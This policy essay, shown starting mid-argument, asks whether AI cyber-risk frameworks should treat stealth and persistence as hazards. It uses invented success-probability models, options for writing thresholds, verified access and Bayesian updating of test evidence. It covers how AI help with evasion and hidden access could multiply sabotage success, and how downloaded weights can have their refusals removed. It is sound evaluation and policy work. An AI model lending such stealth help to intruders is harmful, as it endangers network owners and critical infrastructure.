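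AI help with staying hidden would loosen this constraint. If attackers could move faster or take over more systems without a matching increase in their risk of discovery, they could attempt operations that used to be too likely to fail. Faster exploitation alone might help them less, because Maschmeyer lists haste among the things that expose an operation.

Maschmeyer tested his theory on just five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and left out operations that only collect information. His evidence therefore supports counting stealth as a hazard more directly in sabotage than in espionage. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, objected in 2022 that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied that these operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If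 he is right, AI that eased the trade-off could matter most in a crisis, when these operations are now least effective.

Maschmeyer also separates two kinds of secrecy. A clandestine operation hides the activity, while a covert one hides who is behind it. A victim who discovers the activity can shut it down, but identifying the attacker doesn't remove them from the network. His argument therefore supports treating stealth as a hazard much more than anonymity. The main worry about anonymity is that attackers who expect no consequences will attack more often, but the evidence that naming state hackers deters them is poor.

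The case for counting tradecraft grows stronger as agents need less human help. An agent that ran whole campaigns without supervision would need offensive capabilities to get into a well-defended network and stay there, and operational capabilities to maintain the campaign's infrastructure, manage its resources and coordinate its parts. Today people can supply whatever the agent lacks. Governments that track only offensive capabilities could misjudge when fully autonomous agents will arrive, and invest in defences too early, too late or in the wrong place. This risk is a reason to measure operational skills even while models are poor at them.

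### Multiplying the steps

A simple model shows when stealth matters most. Suppose an operation succeeds only if the intruder gets in, stays hidden for long enough and then achieves the intended effect. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well:

success = access × staying hidden × final effect

The table uses invented values for a long sabotage operation, where staying hidden is hard, and for quick extortion, where it is easy.

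| Change | Long operation | Quick extortion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 |
| Perfect access | 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 (twice as likely) | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 (twice as likely) |
| Better stealth | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 (five times as likely) | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 (1.1 times as likely) |

Improving one term can multiply the result by at most one divided by that term's starting value. Perfect stealth could make the long operation ten times as likely to succeed, but it would make the extortionist only 11% more likely to succeed. A test that measures only access would miss most of the possible gain for the long operation and very little of it for the extortionist.

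A future improvement in stealth could do the most harm in long operations, but the large improvements that evaluators have measured were in other skills. In Irregular's tests, Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in exploitation but hardly at all in evasion. If the average scores from those tests were terms in the model, better exploitation would have raised the chance of success by about 18% and better evasion by 2%.

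The model also leaves out repeated attempts. An attacker with a one in 40 chance per target who tries 40 unrelated targets has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, with no improvement in stealth. That suits criminals who don't mind which company pays. A spy targeting one particular ministry can't spread the risk this way, because a failed attempt may put that ministry on guard. Staying hidden is also all or nothing in the model, which fits sabotage better than espionage, since spies keep whatever they collected before discovery.

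*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds much larger models on the same principle. The models cover nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To succeed, an attacker has to complete every ATT&CK tactic in the model.

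In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. AI helped most with the tactics Initial Access, Execution (running code on the victim's machine) and Impact (the final damage). These results are only weak evidence that tradecraft is a minor concern, because the study was poorly suited to detecting AI's help with it. To avoid counting the same success twice, Murray and colleagues sometimes left evasion out or set its success rate at 100%, and in those models AI couldn't improve it as a separate step. They also estimated AI's contribution from scores on Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, and BountyBench, which asks AI systems to detect, exploit or patch 40 real software flaws. Neither benchmark measures how long an intruder stays hidden. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

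Their handling of infrastructure is more useful. They sometimes assumed that attackers who launch an attack already have the resources for it, and counted failures to obtain those resources as fewer attempts per year. On that view, AI help with covert infrastructure would mainly increase the number of attacks and have less effect on each attack's chance of success. The three-term model would not capture any of this increase.

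### The case against

Companies hire testers to attack them, and these testers need to stay hidden for much the same reason that intruders do. If a tester sets off every alarm on the first day, a bank learns little about its security staff. If developers refused all help with stealth, testers would lose a tool that could make long tests cheaper, while a determined intruder might find another model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that anyone will try to restrict AI's hacking capabilities fully, because defenders have so much to gain from them.

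Defenders' need for these skills is a good argument against banning help with them, but a much weaker one against counting that help as a hazard. Developers already count finding exploits as a hazard, even though defenders need that skill too. Testers also need less help than intruders do. They have to hide from the client's security staff, but they have no reason to defeat a police investigation, because somebody at the client knows who they are. Developers could therefore restrict help with avoiding attribution with less harm to defenders, although such help also adds less to an attacker's chance of success.

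Many people outside the security industry, such as journalists protecting a source or dissidents avoiding their government, have lawful reasons to hide their identity. A broad rule against help with anonymity would hurt them. A definition can avoid most of this harm by tying the hazard to unauthorised access. Helping someone read the news anonymously wouldn't count as a hazard, but helping someone control a stranger's computer anonymously would. This distinction is easy to apply in a capability test, where the evaluator sets the task. It is much harder to apply to individual requests, because someone asking for help with a relay doesn't have to say what it will carry.

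Requests for help with evasion are also a poor way to find dangerous users. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, these requests were about as common among the lowest-risk users as among the highest-risk ones. If 5% of accounts belonged to dangerous users, and 85% of those users and 84% of the others asked about evasion, such a request would raise the estimated chance that a user is dangerous from 5% to only about 5.1%. This is a strong reason not to judge users by these requests alone, but it has little bearing on whether a model that is very good at evasion would be dangerous, because better answers can make a common request much more harmful.

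A more serious objection is that much of the worst harm happens quickly. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the only cyber campaign to make a state declare an emergency was a ransomware campaign by the criminal group Conti. He added that in one recent year, most meetings of COBRA, the British government's emergency committee, were about ransomware. Among uses of AI, he worried most about gangs using it to understand the data they steal, so that they can put more pressure on victims. In the extortion example, raising the final term from 0.5 to 1 would double the chance of success, a far larger gain than perfect stealth would bring. An evaluator who cared mainly about extortion and could add only one test should probably test something other than stealth.

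But developers can list more than one hazard, and pre-positioned access could lead to a different kind of harm. An intruder hidden in many power and water networks could damage them all in the same week during a war, and past losses are a poor guide to that risk.

Developers could also answer that their "end-to-end" thresholds already cover tradecraft. On a broad reading many do, but a threshold can cover tradecraft without requiring anyone to test for it. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level without needing any result on how long the model could stay hidden. Adding stealth to the definition wouldn't have changed that level, though it could have changed which kinds of help OpenAI blocks. This change would matter most for a model that is mediocre at exploits but good at maintaining access that someone else obtained.

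### Four ways to write it in

A hypothetical model, X, reliably exploits flaws in well-protected software and can take over an unguarded practice network every time, but nobody has tested whether it can stay hidden. In the long operation, X's access term is close to 1. If X is no better than other attackers at staying hidden, the chance of success is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If X can raise the middle term, the chance of staying hidden, to 0.5, the chance of success is 0.25. X's known abilities therefore double the original figure of 0.025, and an ability to stay hidden could bring the total increase to tenfold.

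A developer could list hidden, lasting access as a separate hazard, next to exploits. X's assessment would then show one entry as met and another as untested, so readers could see the gap. Deciding how much ability is too much is harder. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises company thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for not making clear what they compare a model with.

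Some developers have used more precise wording. The AI company Magic's criteria include a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Under an early version of OpenAI's framework, a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. A similar test for tradecraft could measure whether the same staff can maintain twice as many undetected footholds with the model as without it. Developers may be open to such a test, since Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework mentions persistence in its tiers for cyber offence.

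Another option is to add a condition to existing thresholds, so that the attack must go undetected, against active defenders, for a stated time. This is more precise, but requiring both capabilities could exclude dangerous models. If the threshold becomes "builds zero-day exploits and stays hidden for 30 days", X no longer meets it, because nobody has shown that X can stay hidden that long, and a dangerous model would lose its safeguards. With "or" instead of "and", X still qualifies through its exploits, and so does a stealthy model with modest exploits. The condition would work best as an explanation of what "end-to-end" means, with any separate threshold for exploits left unchanged.

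The stated time has to be long enough to matter but still practical to test. If the detection rate is constant, an evaluator would need about 130 run-days with no detections to be 95% confident that a model has at least an even chance of lasting 30 days. For 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, the evaluator would need about 530. A 30-day threshold requires much less testing, but it could cover models that defenders would catch long before they caught a typical spy.

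Under a presumption, the developer treats a model as able to stay hidden unless tests show that it can't, much as OpenAI tightened Astra's safeguards when it could not rule out Critical capability. X would count as a hazard immediately. If X is in fact easy to detect, the developer could show this with a few short runs. It makes sense to ask for that proof because it takes far less testing than proving that a model can hide for months.

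The presumption should apply only once a model passes a test of exploitation or autonomy, because otherwise it would cover systems that can't complete even a simple intrusion. It would also give the developer a reason to prefer tests in which its own agent does badly, so an outside evaluator should check that the agent had a good scaffold and enough computing power, and that refusals didn't cause the failures. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, so disagreements are likely.

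Rules on how X is used don't depend on what X can do, so the developer could introduce them before anyone measured X's stealth. The developer decides which requests its models will answer, and offers more help to defenders whose identity and purpose it has verified. X would then refuse to help a stranger keep access to a company's network but could help a tester the company had hired.

AI companies have to verify the job as well as the customer. Integrity Technology Group, the information security company that managed a network of infected devices, might have passed a simple check of its business. European bank tests suggest a better method, in which the bank's control team would confirm to the AI company that the bank has agreed to the test. Such checks would probably burden independent researchers and small firms the most, and some would lose access to help they wanted for good reasons.

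Verified access also works only while the developer controls the model. If anyone can download X, users can remove its refusals and skip the checks. The National Academies expect controlled access to slow the spread of offensive capabilities for a while, but doubt that it will last. Lohn treats control over access as a separate question from how capable AI becomes. Access rules can reduce what unverified users get from X this year, but X would be just as capable if somebody stole it.

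| Option | Result for X today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate named hazard | Exploits met, stealth untested | The developer can leave stealth untested |
| Added condition, joined with "and" | X falls below the threshold | Safeguards end because evidence is missing |
| Added condition, joined with "or" | X still qualifies through its exploits | Nobody has to test stealth once exploits qualify |
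| Presumption | X counts for both exploits and stealth | A harmless model may face restrictions |
| Rules on use, with verified access | Only verified defenders get the most sensitive help | The rules fail if X's weights become public |

For X, a presumption combined with rules on use looks best. The presumption gives the developer a reason to test stealth and to protect X from theft, and the rules keep the model useful to defenders in the meantime. A separate entry in the published assessment would take little extra work and would let outsiders see whether the tests took place. Only the "and" condition would leave people less safe than the current wording does.

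### Combining partial evidence

In practice, a developer would soon have some inconclusive evidence about X's stealth. Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no thresholds and propose Bayesian networks for using such evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as a model's skill, the strength of the defences and the outcome of an attack. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for others.

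The simplest version has one unknown, whether X can stay hidden for long enough, and several test results that depend on it. Suppose experts start with a 20% probability that X can (all numbers here are invented). For each test result, they estimate how likely that result would be if X had the ability and if X did not.

| Evidence | Likelihood if X can stay hidden | Likelihood if it can't | Updated probability |
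|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' starting judgement | – | – | 20% |
| X passes short evasion tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% |
| X keeps access through restarts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 53% |
| Human defenders catch X in a short trial | 0.2 | 0.8 | 22% |

A probability of 20% means odds of one to four, or 0.25. The first result is 2.25 times as likely (0.9/0.4) if X has the ability as it is if X lacks it, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625, which is a probability of 36%. The other rows work the same way.

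The developer can use these probabilities to estimate X's chance of success in the model of a long operation, where it was 25% with the ability and 5% without it. The weighted average starts at 9%, rises to about 16% after the first two tests and falls back to about 9% after the trial.

An evaluator can also use the calculation to choose the next test. The probability was 53% before the trial. It fell to 22% because X was caught, and would have risen to about 82% if X had escaped detection. Few other affordable tests would change the estimate that much in either direction, so the trial is worth paying for even if it costs more than another set of short tasks.

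Multiplying the odds this way assumes that, if the experts already knew whether X can stay hidden, one test result wouldn't help them predict another. That may be wrong for the first two tests, since a model with good general engineering skills might pass both without being especially stealthy. A larger network can include general skill as a shared cause, so that the developer doesn't count the same strength twice.

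Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks is scarce, that experts disagree, and that simple networks that record only success or failure lose information about partial successes. The network also needs continual revision as attackers and defences change. The result can depend heavily on the starting judgement. An expert who began at 50% and accepted every other number in the table would end at 53% instead of 22%. Murray and colleagues found that estimates of AI's contribution varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so experts may disagree most about the strongest models.

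A presumption also needs a cut-off, because no test will bring the probability that X is stealthy down to zero. If leaving a stealthy X unrestricted would do ten times as much harm as restricting a noisy one, the developer should keep the restrictions while that probability is above roughly 10%. At 22%, X would still count as a hazard even though defenders had caught it. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would lift the restrictions below 50%. Jackson and colleagues hold that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, and that no statistical method can answer it.
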